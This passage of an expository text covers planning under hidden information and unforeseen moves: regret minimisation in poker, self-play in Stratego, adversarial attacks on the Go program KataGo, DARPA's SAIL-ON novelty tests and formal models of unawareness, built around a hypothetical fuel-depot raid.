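The odds in individual rounds keep swinging like this, but their average moves towards 62.5% north for Blue and 37.5% north for Red. Zinkevich and colleagues also proved a limit on how far off the average can be. In a game as small as the depot, each side's average regret after 10,000 rounds is at most about 0.14, so Blue's averaged strategy can lose at most about 0.28 a night more than the equilibrium strategy.

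A poker player makes decisions at many points in a hand and can't distinguish situations that differ only in the opponent's cards. Game theorists call a group of such situations an *information set*, and a player must use the same odds throughout it. For an information set I and an action a, the regret after T rounds is

R(I, a) = (1/T) × the sum over all rounds of π(I) × [u(I, a) − u(I)]

In this formula, u(I) is the player's average payoff from I with the strategy it used in that round, and u(I, a) is what the payoff would have been if it had always chosen a there. The weight π(I) is the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices would lead to I if the player tried to get there. This is the "counterfactual" part, since the player may normally avoid that situation. The probability of choosing a in the next round is then

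R⁺(I, a) / the sum of R⁺(I, b) over every available action b

where R⁺ is the regret if it is positive and zero otherwise. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's overall regret can't exceed the sum of these positive regrets across its information sets. The program can therefore work on each information set separately, without comparing complete plans for the whole game.

### Solving a smaller game

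Regret minimisation needs every action in its tables, whereas a chess search skips some replies. Programmers therefore usually make the game smaller before using regret minimisation.

Zinkevich and colleagues made poker small enough to plan for by grouping similar hands. They scored each hand by its chance of winning, with a bonus for hands that could still become either very strong or very weak. They then sorted the hands into ten equal groups and split each group into ten smaller ones after each new round of cards. This reduced the number of information sets from about 319 trillion to 57 million. Four processors completed two billion rounds of play in less than fourteen days.

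The resulting strategy had an exploitability of 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand, while a player who always folds loses 750 thousandths. But the 2.2 figure was for the smaller game, where the opponent also had to treat all hands in a bucket alike. Zinkevich and colleagues warned that an opponent who used strategies outside the abstraction might still exploit the strategy. They couldn't compute its exploitability in the full game, so they also tested it against other strong poker programs.

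In no-limit poker, programs usually have to group bets as well as cards, because a player can bet any amount up to all their chips. A program's model might include only a few bet sizes. If the opponent bet some other amount, the standard approach used to be to round it to a nearby size in the model, according to *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018).

An opponent can exploit the way a poker program rounds bets. Suppose the pot holds $100 and the program's model includes bets of $50 and $100. The opponent bets $70, and the program rounds this down to $50. If there is no further betting, calling a $50 bet is worthwhile with any hand that wins at least 25% of the time, while calling a $70 bet requires about 29%. The program will therefore lose money by calling with some hands it should fold. An opponent who notices this can keep betting $70 with strong hands.

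### How Libratus handled unlisted bets

*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) explains the methods behind Libratus, the first program to beat top human players at two-player no-limit hold'em. Before play began, Libratus had a *blueprint*, an approximate solution to an abstracted version of the game. When an opponent bet an amount that wasn't in the abstraction, the program built and solved a new subgame during play, starting immediately after the bet and using the actual amount instead of relying on rounding. It could repeat this process later in the hand.

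In chess, a program can work out the best move from the current position alone. This doesn't work in poker, because the right strategy for one part of the game can depend on what the opponent could have gained elsewhere. Brown and Sandholm demonstrate this with a game in which only player 1 sees how a coin landed. Player 1 can sell the coin, which gains 50 cents on average if it landed heads and costs 50 cents if it landed tails. If player 1 doesn't sell, player 2 guesses how the coin landed. Player 2 wins a dollar from player 1 if the guess is correct and pays player 1 a dollar if it is wrong.

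Player 2 should guess heads 25% of the time and tails 75%. Player 1 then does equally well by selling or playing, however the coin landed. If the selling prices are swapped, so that tails is worth more, player 2 should guess heads 75% of the time instead. The guessing part of the game is the same either way, so nobody could find the right odds by studying only that part.

Assuming that the opponent has followed the blueprint up to now makes planning simpler, but the opponent can exploit the assumption. In one of Brown and Sandholm's examples, player 1's blueprint is to play on three-quarters of the time when the coin lands heads and half the time when it lands tails. If player 1 follows it, heads is more likely whenever player 2 has to guess, so a player 2 who solves the subgame on that assumption will guess heads every time. Player 1 can then play on only with tails and win a dollar each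 time.

Safe methods of solving a subgame don't assume that the opponent has followed the blueprint. One method adds an imaginary choice at the start of the subgame, which lets the opponent leave and collect whatever they could have won there against the blueprint. This choice ensures that the new strategy is no more exploitable than the blueprint. When the opponent makes an unlisted bet, the program looks for a reply that leaves them no better off than a listed bet would have. Brown and Sandholm found that this approach did significantly better than rounding.

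A $70 bet was missing from the abstraction, but the rules of poker gave Libratus everything it needed to build the new subgame without help: how many chips went into the pot, what the opponent could do next and how the hand would end. Blue's program couldn't add a column for the fields this way, because someone would first have to enter that trucks can cross the fields and how much damage a raid from that direction would do.

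### Programs that play themselves

In Stratego, the number of ways to arrange the hidden pieces makes it impractical to keep a table of regrets. *Self-play reinforcement learning* uses a neural network instead. It starts with the rules and a network that plays more or less at random. The network plays both sides, and after each batch of games the training program adjusts it so that it is more likely to choose moves that did better than expected. The trained network assigns a probability to each legal move in any position, including positions that never came up in training.

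Self-play can cycle through the same strategies when information is hidden. A rock-paper-scissors program that always shifts towards whatever beats its current strategy will move from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Researchers therefore slow the changes and keep the choices partly random so that the strategy can settle near an equilibrium.

DeepMind's DeepNash learned both how to arrange its pieces in Stratego and how to move them. It did no search, because existing search methods couldn't cope with so many possible arrangements. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents it as the first program to reach the level of human experts at the game. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that DeepNash ranked third among players on the website Gravon and won nearly every match against other Stratego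 programs.

Sokota and colleagues dispute how much DeepNash's results against humans showed. DeepNash won 42 of its 50 counted games on Gravon, but most strong players had left the site by then, and the site's final 2022 ranking lists only 25 people. Its opponents also didn't know they were playing a program, so they had no reason to look for weaknesses a program might repeat. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who faced it won. Sokota's team built a rival program, so they had some stake in this criticism, but the championship results support it.

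### Ataraxos

Sokota and colleagues' program, Ataraxos, combines self-play with search. They posted their results in November 2025, and *Nature* published them in its 1 October 2026 issue.

Ataraxos uses one network to place its forty pieces, one at a time, and another to move them. The move network also predicts who will win, in addition to giving the odds of each move. The two networks learned together over 163 million games. During training, the researchers rewarded randomness and gradually reduced the reward. Reducing it too slowly left the program weak, while reducing it too quickly made the program improve rapidly at first but then become predictable and often easy to exploit.

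They then trained a *belief network* on games between copies of the finished program. It takes in everything a player can see, including how each piece has moved, and estimates the identities of the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos samples some plausible arrangements from the belief network instead of going through all the possible ones. For each move it is considering, it plays these arrangements forward up to forty turns, with the move network choosing for both sides, and averages the predicted results. It then adjusts the move network's odds towards the moves that did best and picks a move at random using the new odds. This takes a little over a second per move.

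The search is designed to make only limited changes to the move network's odds. In the team's tests, the network alone had an Elo rating of 2095, and adding search raised it to 2218. On this scale, a player rated 100 higher than an opponent is expected to score about 64% of the available points. When the researchers removed the term that kept the new odds close to the network's own, the rating fell to 1733, far below the network's rating without search. They concluded that the search was planning against an imagined opponent with the move network's quirks, which other opponents didn't share.

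In July 2025, Ataraxos played twenty games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, winning 15, losing 1 and drawing 4. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, the team's archive of the games, says the program used a fixed strategy throughout. Niemeijer knew it wouldn't adapt, so he could look for a weakness in one game and exploit it in the next. Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026) reports that the series lasted three weeks, which gave him time to study between games. A near-equilibrium strategy should hold up here because its safety doesn't depend on keeping the odds secret. The match is good evidence that an expert can't quickly find a weakness in Ataraxos, but twenty games against one person can't rule out weaknesses.

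| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Training games | About 5.5 billion | About 163 million |
| Hardware | 1,024 TPU nodes for 2–3 months | 16 H100 processors for a week, then 4 for four days |
| Estimated cost at 2025 prices | $3–4.5 million | Less than $8,000 |
| Search during play | No | Yes |
| Demonstration games at a world championship | 19 wins, 9 losses | 38 wins, 2 losses |

The table's figures come from Sokota and colleagues, and the estimate for DeepNash relies partly on one developer's memory of how long training took. Infobae reports that Ataraxos had 39 wins and 2 losses at the championship, but the researchers count 38 wins in 40 games. Ataraxos and DeepNash never played each other. When the researchers proposed a match, DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked.

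Ataraxos learned through self-play, without records of human games, and it plays differently from human experts. It often puts its flag in a back corner, which people consider hard to defend, and it tries some bluffs that they think are too risky. A program that learns what is plausible from human examples might rarely try these moves. Self-play can therefore find good moves that experts neglect, as long as the rules allow them.

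The team used similar methods for Hanabi, a card game in which all the players cooperate. When every player in a three-player game used the program's search, they got a perfect score in about 90% of games. But the players were all versions of the same program, so the result doesn't show how well it would cooperate with unfamiliar partners who play differently.

The result shows that a program facing this much hidden information doesn't need to consider every possibility if it can sample the likely ones and keep its own play hard to predict. However, the program could represent every kind of hidden fact from the start. Each unknown piece had to be one of twelve types, such as a spy or a bomb, and Niemeijer couldn't add new types.

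The program also learned from an exact simulator, which its designers built to handle roughly ten million board updates a second. They could play millions of games because they knew exactly what each move did. The match didn't test what would happen if an opponent did something the simulator had no rule for.

One rule differed between training and the match. Training games ended in a draw after 100 moves without a battle, while the website that hosted the match allowed 200. Ataraxos still played well, but the researchers knew about the difference in advance and gave the network the number of moves as a fraction of the limit, so the same input worked under either rule.

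## How opponents win with moves the program did not consider

Pim Niemeijer had twenty games to find a weakness in Ataraxos. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) used a computer for a similar search, which allowed far more games. They trained a second program to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by self-play and chooses its moves with Monte Carlo tree search.

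### Training a program to beat KataGo

The attacking program started with a random network and played against a frozen copy of KataGo, which did not learn from the games. In ordinary self-play, a program's search uses its own network to predict the opponent's replies. The attacker's search used KataGo's network instead, so the researchers needed to be able to run that network on any position, though they didn't need access to its weights. The attacker would have learned little from losing every game, so they began with early, weak versions of KataGo. They moved on to stronger versions as the attacker improved, and later gave KataGo more search.

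The first weakness the attacker found in the Go program KataGo was in how games end. A game of Go is over when both players pass, and the attacker got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the computer rules it was set to use. This worked 99.9% of the time when KataGo played without search. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games of the next test.

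The researchers repeated the training against the patched version of KataGo, and the new attacker found a more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker leaves some stones inside KataGo's area, where they look lost, and KataGo surrounds them with a ring of its own stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it, which decides the game. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes one game in which the encirclement began on move 74 and took more than a hundred moves. In these games, KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

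| KataGo's search per move | Attacker's wins | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits per move. At ten million visits, it takes over an hour to choose a single move on high-end consumer hardware. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

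The attacker is bad at Go. Tony Wang, a novice on the team, beat it convincingly in one of the project's *Human games*. KataGo beats professionals, the attacker beats KataGo, and a novice beats the attacker, much as in rock-paper-scissors.

People can also use the method. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who co-wrote the paper, learned it from records of the attacker's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead that would let a professional beat practically anyone.

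The attacking program did much worse against programs it hadn't trained on, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. But Pelrine beat Leela Zero too, and others have beaten ELF OpenGo and several other programs in the same way. An opponent could therefore practise on a public program and use what it learned against a private one.

### Why self-play left the hole

Every move in these games was legal and KataGo could represent all of them, so the attack was a response it could have examined but did not. Researchers had some reason to expect self-play to find such attacks, because an idealised form of self-play converges on an equilibrium strategy.

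Real training, however, covers only the positions that the program reaches, and two copies of the same network make the same mistakes. If the network wrongly evaluates a ring of stones as safe, neither copy tries to capture one. The copy that builds a ring therefore never loses a game because of it, and training does not correct the mistake. Such rings are also very rare in normal play, so the network gets little practice with them.

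Search only partly makes up for this, because it relies on the same network. KataGo may well examine the attacker's next move but give the resulting position the wrong value. The search detects the danger to the ring only when it gets close to the capture, and by then it is usually too late to save the stones.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, had known about the weakness for some time. Writing as lightvector in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, he recalled testing several other programs in about 2020 or 2021 and finding that they shared it. Enthusiasts and professionals had played against KataGo since 2019, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had used the weakness to win before they did. Good results against strong human players, including those of Ataraxos, are therefore weak evidence that a program has no such flaw.

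A program that learns the rules of chess from examples can fail in a more basic way, by making an illegal move. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes an attacker that makes only legal moves and always chooses the one most likely to draw an illegal reply from the model. This tests whether the model has learned the rules, which KataGo's designers could take for granted.

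### Three attempts at a defence

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to fix this weakness. They wanted a program that avoids game-losing blunders a person wouldn't make, and that no opponent can learn to beat reliably with a little training.

The simplest defence was to train KataGo on positions with looping groups. Since December 2022, some of its self-play games have started from hand-written positions of this kind, at first 0.08% of games and later a few tenths of a percent. KataGo soon defended well against the original attacker. But when Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against a version from May 2023, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different loop.

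Tseng and colleagues then attacked later versions, which had at least twice as much of this practice. One of their attackers uses a trick that doesn't involve a loop. KataGo gives up two stones as if it could capture one back, but the rules forbid the recapture because it would repeat an earlier board position. The blunder also brings a dead group of the attacker's stones back to life. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network's input even marks each move the rule forbids. But the rule seldom matters in ordinary games, so self-play may have done little to train the network to account for it.

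In the second defence, the researchers trained attacker and defender in turn for nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, until its results stopped improving. The researchers then trained a new attacker against the improved defender. The final defender beat all the attackers it had trained against, usually more than 95% of the time, but often lost to the next one. A separate attacker that had never played the intermediate versions also found a loop that worked.

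The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring patches of the board. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for group safety that fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program won two of three games against professionals, but a retrained attacker beat it with another loop.

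| Program under attack | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Loop | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Loop | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger loop | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round defender | Loop by the ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round defender | Loop by a separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
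| Nine-round defender | Loop by a separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer program | Loop | 65,536 | 78% |

The successful loops differed in size, location and the shape of the stones inside them. A person would find these differences minor and all the loops about equally easy to defend against. The programs seem to have learned the particular loops they practised on without learning what the loops had in common. Since changing the network didn't help either, Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, although they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer or another design would solve the problem.

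KataGo has since changed design. In August 2026, the analysis service AI Sensei announced in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that it had switched to KataGo's new transformer networks, which make fewer mistakes in complicated fights. The announcement covers strength in ordinary play and doesn't mention looping attacks. Tseng and colleagues' transformer was weaker than KataGo, so their result may not apply to the new networks, but it is a reason not to assume that the new design removed the weakness. Testing this would require training a new attacker against the new networks.

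### A raid by river

KataGo had every move in its model, but a planner's model can leave some out. Suppose the depot stands on a river and Red has boats. Blue loses 20 if Red raids by river and the patrol is elsewhere, but Blue's table contains only the two roads.

Blue follows its equilibrium strategy for the two roads, which limits its average loss to 3.75 if Red uses a road. Red comes by river instead. The patrol is always on one of the roads, so Blue loses 20 every time. Switching roads at random doesn't protect Blue, because Red doesn't need to guess which road is empty.

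If the river had been in the table, Blue could have used the same method as before. Let r be the share of nights on which the patrol guards the river, and suppose it spends the other nights on the north road. A raid by river then costs Blue 20 × (1 − r) on average, and a raid from the north costs 10 × r. Setting these equal gives Blue's best odds:

20 × (1 − r) = 10 × r, so r = 20/30 = 2/3

Blue then loses an average of 20 × 1/3 = 6.67 per raid. The south road is now unguarded every night, but Blue loses only 6 to a raid there, so Red does better elsewhere. Blue can't reduce its loss by guarding the south occasionally. If Red attacks from the north two thirds of the time and by river one third, Blue loses 6.67 on average when it guards either of those routes, and 13.33 when it guards the south.

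| Blue's plan | Loss from the north | Loss from the south | Loss by river |
|---|---|---|---|
| North 62.5%, south 37.5% | 3.75 | 3.75 | 20 |
| North 33.3%, river 66.7% | 6.67 | 6 | 6.67 |

Blue's loss is 16.25 more than it expected. Of this, 2.92 comes from the river, since a third route makes Red stronger even when Blue knows about it. The other 13.33 comes from leaving the river out of the model. With the river included, Blue should stop guarding the south road altogether.

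After the first raid, Blue's program has some evidence that its model is wrong. The table allows only losses of 0, 6 and 10, so a loss of 20 shouldn't be possible. If the loss had been 10, the program might have recorded the raid as an ordinary attack from the north and carried on as before. Even if it detects the error, it still has to work out that the cause was a boat and find a better plan.

### Changing the rules during play

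DARPA, the US military's research agency, set up a programme called SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty) to study this kind of problem. *NovPhy* (2023), which describes a set of physical reasoning tasks, gives the programme's definition of novelty as a situation that violates a stated or unstated assumption in a program's model of the world. The model includes other agents, so an opponent who behaves in a new way counts as novel.

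Some teams in the programme created novelties and others built programs to cope with them. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) lists eight levels of novelty: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events. At the depot, a boat would be a new object and crossing the river would be a new action. If Red began stealing fuel instead of destroying it, that would be a new goal. Teams also graded novelties as easy, medium or hard, based on how hard they were to detect and deal with.

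One of the tests used the board game Monopoly. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports how one team's program did in a test run by independent evaluators, whom DARPA paid separately. In each trial, the program played 100 games against three simple opponents that the evaluators had written. The evaluators introduced a change during one of the games and kept it in place for the rest of the trial. They scored how accurately the program detected the change and how often it won.

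With no change, the program won 76% of its games. The evaluators then tried three types of change at three levels of difficulty. The program's detection accuracy ranged from 32% to 90%, and in six of the nine cases it was 52% or lower. Its win rate stayed above 60% in eight cases but fell to 29% in the ninth, barely above the 25% expected for each of four equal players.

Detecting a change and coping with it were fairly separate. In the case where the program won only 29% of its games, its detection accuracy was 48%. A rival detected that change less often but won 43% of its games. Under another hard change, the program's detection accuracy was only 32%, yet it won 82% of its games, more than under the normal rules. That change may have made little difference to good play, or even helped the program, so a high win rate after a change isn't enough to show that a program has adapted.

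The Monopoly test was easier than the river scenario in some ways. The evaluators chose changes to test the program, whereas Red would choose one to do the most damage. Each change also stayed in place, so a program that missed it in one game could notice it in a later one, while Blue might lose the depot on the first night. Somebody also had to think of each change and write it into the game's software beforehand. This doesn't invalidate the test, since the program had no warning, but the scores apply only to surprises the evaluators could imagine.

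In *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain*, Navy researchers Chadwick, Chao and colleagues (2023) sorted possible military surprises into the programme's types of novelty so that they could test its programs in military settings. They planned to measure how well each program detects a novelty, works out what it is and adjusts to it.

### Human holes and bigger computers

People also lose to moves they didn't consider. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone head start. Prediction software put his chance of winning at 99% at the start of each game. According to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*, he lost the first game after struggling with an unfamiliar move and later miscalculating.

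Two days later he changed his opening to a long standard sequence that settled about a quarter of the board within 53 moves. This left KataGo fewer ways to surprise him, and he won. He also won the deciding game, by 11.5 points. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that he had studied KataGo for months and still wasn't confident that he could beat it consistently with the same head start. The world's best player needs a head start to win an ordinary game against KataGo, which makes it stranger that an amateur can beat such programs with a ring of stones.

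People have weaknesses too, but they seem to fix theirs more easily. A novice can learn to defend against the looping attack from a short explanation, and the same defence works against loops of other shapes. KataGo trained on many looping positions and still lost to new ones. A released network also stays the same until somebody retrains it, so an opponent can repeat a trick that worked. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program that updates itself during play might resist such attacks better.

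The comparison is a little unfair to the programs, because nobody can freeze a copy of Shin and train an attacker against it. The original looping attack took the equivalent of roughly six years of training on one graphics processor. With that much training against a copy of Shin, an attacker might find moves that beat him every time. In the forum thread about Pelrine's wins, another participant said that humans and AIs both have gaps in their understanding, possibly different ones. If so, a person checking a program's plan may catch some mistakes that a second copy of the program would miss.

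More computing does help against attacks like these. The original attacker's win rate fell from 97% to 72% as KataGo's search grew from about four thousand visits to ten million. The separate attacker that beat the nine-round defender 81% of the time at 512 visits won only 4% of the time at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing, and they think training against a large enough collection of attacks might remove the weakness completely. But finding the attacks took eighteen times as much computing as the defence did in their nine rounds. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or using methods like DeepNash's, which might find such attacks without help.

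For now the attacker has the advantage. The ninth attacker needed only about a quarter of the computing that went into the defender it beat, and it had to find just one loop that worked. An opponent would need a copy of the program, or one much like it, to practise on. Keeping a military planner secret might therefore delay an attack, but the looping attack worked against many separately built Go programs, which suggests that secrecy wouldn't be enough.

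None of this would help Blue with the river unless somebody first added it to the model and gave Red some boats.

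## Reasoning about possibilities one has not thought of

Blue's table had no column for the river, so a forecast made from it would give a raid by river no probability. In ordinary probability, a forecaster lists the possible outcomes and divides 100% among them. If the list contains only the north road and the south road, their probabilities add up to 100%, which leaves none for the river.

Putting the river on Blue's list with a probability of zero would mean that Blue had ruled it out, which is different from never having thought of it. Someone who has considered boats and ruled them out would sell insurance against a river raid for a penny, while someone who has never thought of boats has no price for it. Bayes' rule, the standard way of updating beliefs on evidence, could also never raise the probability above zero, because it multiplies each earlier probability by a measure of how well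 that possibility predicted the evidence.

### A game with a missing move

Game theorists usually assume that every player knows all the moves in a game. *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2007) drops this assumption and starts with a small game between two players, A and B. If A and B were countries, A would decide whether to open its border, and if it did, B would decide whether to raid or trade.

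| What happens | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the border closed | 1 | 1 |
| A opens the border and B raids | 0 | 2 |
| A opens the border and B trades | 2 | 3 |

If A knows about all three outcomes, it can work out that B would rather trade than raid, so it opens the border and gets 2. But if A has never thought of trade, it expects opening the border to lead to a raid, so it keeps the border closed and gets 1.

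At the depot, overlooking one of Red's moves made Blue's plan look better than it was. Here, A's oversight makes a good plan look bad, because the move A missed benefits both A and B.

### Why one list of states fails

Economists usually model knowledge with a set of *states*, each a complete description of one way the world might be. An event is a set of states, such as all those in which B trades. In *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) proved that these standard models can't represent unawareness in any useful way.

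In one of their examples, a man having a house built fails to foresee that city regulations will forbid the driveway where he wants it. He doesn't know about the regulations, but it would be absurd to say he knows that he doesn't know about them. Their proof uses three axioms that describe this condition, stated here for country A and trade.

- *Plausibility*: if A is unaware of trade, it doesn't know that B will trade, and it doesn't know that it doesn't know this.
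- *KU introspection*: A never knows that it is unaware of trade in particular, since knowing this would mean having trade in mind.
- *AU introspection*: if A is unaware of trade, it is also unaware of being unaware of trade.

Standard models usually also assume *necessitation*, which means that a player knows anything that is true in every state. For example, A knows that B either trades or doesn't.

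Now suppose that A is unaware of trade. By AU introspection, it is also unaware of this unawareness. Plausibility applies to any event, including A's own unawareness, so A doesn't know that it doesn't know that it is unaware of trade. But KU introspection makes "A doesn't know that it is unaware of trade" true in every state, and necessitation then implies that A knows it. This is a contradiction, so A can't have been unaware of trade, and the same argument works for any other event. In symbols, the proof takes one line:

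U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅

U(E) is the set of states in which A is unaware of event E, and K(E) is the set of states in which A knows E. The symbol ¬ means "not", Ω is the set of all states, and ∅ is the empty set.

Giving up necessitation doesn't help much. Many models also assume that if A knows B is trading salt, then A knows B is trading. With this assumption in place of necessitation, a player who is unaware of even one thing knows nothing. Dekel and colleagues then tried a much weaker requirement, that a player who is aware of trade knows that "if B trades, B trades". Even so, in any given state a player is either aware of everything, or unaware of everything and knows nothing.

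Some economists had hoped to represent unawareness as a failure to draw conclusions, but an example that Dekel and colleagues discuss shows a problem with this approach. Sherlock Holmes notices that the dog didn't bark and the cat didn't howl. He concludes that nobody broke in, because the dog would have barked at a man and the cat would have howled at a dog. Watson hears the same silence and concludes nothing. He doesn't know whether there was a human intruder, and in the model he doesn't know that he doesn't know, which looks like unawareness. But the model also makes him aware that he is unaware of a human intruder, so he would have to know exactly what he hadn't thought of.

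Dekel and colleagues blame the contradiction on these models' use of the same states for both the analyst's and the player's descriptions of the world. An analyst who knows about trade will write states in which B either trades or doesn't. But if trade has never occurred to A, "B trades" should be neither true nor false in the states A has in mind. The researchers sketch a model that avoids the contradiction by giving the player separate, less complete states.

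Some theorists think the theorem proves less than this. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, argues that any player who is unaware of something violates necessitation, so necessitation is no basis for rejecting the standard model, and proposes a revised version that allows for unawareness. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) distinguishes three notions of awareness and argues that standard states may be inadequate for only one of them. The dispute is largely about which axioms a definition of unawareness should satisfy. Whoever is right, a designer who uses the same list of states for the world and for what the planner has in mind assumes that the planner's list is complete.

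### Giving each player its own game

*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2005) replaces the single set of states with several sets, arranged by how much their vocabulary can express. In the border game, the states in a lower set describe only borders and raids, while those in a higher set also describe trade. Each state in the higher set has a version in the lower set that leaves out trade.

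If A is unaware of trade, every state it considers possible is in the lower set, even though the real state is in the higher one. A can still know everything it can express, such as that B either raids or doesn't. The contradiction disappears because "A doesn't know that it is unaware of trade" can't be expressed in the lower set, so A doesn't have to know it.

Different players can also overlook different possibilities. Suppose the owner of a firm has thought of a lawsuit that could reduce its value, while a buyer has thought of an invention that could increase it. If neither has thought of the other's possibility, both may be happy to trade at today's price, each believing the other is making a mistake or hasn't noticed anything.

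Halpern and Rêgo apply a similar idea to game trees. They describe the game as an all-knowing modeller would see it, add a game for each view that a player might hold, and specify which of these games each player believes it is playing at each of its moves. This lets them study what A believes about B's awareness. Suppose both countries have thought of trade, but A thinks there is a probability p that B hasn't. An unaware B would raid, so opening the border gives A an average payoff of 2 × (1 − p), compared with 1 for keeping it closed. A therefore opens the border if p is less than a half, and both countries gain from trade, but if p is more than a half, A keeps it closed and they miss out on that gain even though both had thought of trade.

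Halpern and Rêgo also extend equilibrium to these games and prove that each has at least one. Each player has a separate strategy for each game it might believe it is playing, and each strategy has to be a best reply within that game. A counts as two different players, one before it discovers trade and one after, because it can't plan for a discovery it doesn't expect. As at the depot, A's best strategy in the game it believes it is playing may do badly if B has a move that isn't in that game.

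*Games with Unawareness* (Feinberg, 2021) also represents the situation as a collection of ordinary games, which specify how each player sees the game and how each thinks the others see it. Feinberg points out that a player may have a narrow view because it is unaware of something or because it deliberately kept only what seemed important. An officer who left the fields out of the depot table for simplicity would give the planning program the same table as one who never noticed them.

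Moves a player hasn't thought of also limit how it can randomise. Foo and Schipper (2026), in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, note that players can't choose in advance between strategies they haven't conceived of. Blue, for example, could not have planned to send its patrol to the river on two nights out of three. They also consider players who reach a situation their own model can't explain and so make up a past that would explain it. Blue's program would do this if it recorded a river raid as an attack from the north. Their theorem requires a condition that rules out such invented pasts, but a real planner may not satisfy that condition.

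### Planning for a move without a name

A planner may suspect that it is missing something without knowing what. Halpern and Rêgo (2018), in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, give the example of a doctor who refers a patient to a cancer specialist. The doctor knows that the specialist is aware of something useful that he isn't, but he can't say what it is. Their logic can express "the doctor knows that there is something he is unaware of" without implying that he knows he is unaware of any particular treatment. This is consistent with KU introspection, which rules out only knowing that one is unaware of a particular thing.

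In a game, Halpern and Rêgo represent such a suspicion with a *virtual move*, something the opponent may be able to do that the player can't name. The player doesn't know what would follow the move, so it estimates the payoffs directly. Halpern and Rêgo compare this to how a chess program scores the position where it stops searching.

Suppose A adds a virtual move for B after the border opens, to stand for a move A has not thought of. If A thinks this move would give B less than 2, it expects B to raid instead and keeps the border closed. If A thinks the move would give B more than 2, it expects B to use it, so A should open the border only if it expects more than 1 for itself. A would therefore open the border if it guessed the payoffs of trade correctly, even without having thought of trade, but would keep it closed if it guessed that the unknown move was a worse kind of raid. A may also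 be wrong to think that B has another move.

A virtual move can therefore change a decision, and the guessed payoffs determine how. Halpern and Rêgo suggest that a country that believes its enemy has a new weapon, but can't imagine what it is, may be more willing to make peace. A player might also delay a decision in the hope of discovering more moves first.

Sometimes a planner has only partial information about a possibility. Halpern and Piermont (2018), in *Partial Awareness*, describe a shopper who has read that quantum computers can factor numbers quickly but doesn't know what makes a computer quantum. She can estimate how much a quantum computer would be worth to her. But if there are two kinds and she wants only one, she can't write a contract that specifies it, because she can't describe the difference. Similarly, Parnas knew that the Soviets might use decoys but couldn't specify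 what would distinguish them from real warheads.

### Searching for a missing move

Now suppose B is the country that hasn't thought of trade. The border stays open, and each day B can either raid, which gives it 2, or look for a better move. To make things as easy as possible for B, suppose it knows that exactly one better move exists and that it is worth 3 a day, but doesn't know what the move is.

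Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, worked out when a search like this can succeed. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a standard model of a single planner making repeated choices. They add an "explore" action, which has some probability D(t) of finding a missing move on the t-th attempt if all the earlier attempts failed. The probability of still not having found it after t attempts is

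(1 − D(1)) × (1 − D(2)) × … × (1 − D(t))

Everything depends on how fast D(t) falls as the failures accumulate.

| Chance of success on attempt t | Still not found after 10 attempts | After 100 attempts | After endless attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5% | 60% | 0.6% | 0% |
| 1/(t + 1) | 9% | 1% | 0% |
| 1/(t + 1)² | 55% | 50.5% | 50% |

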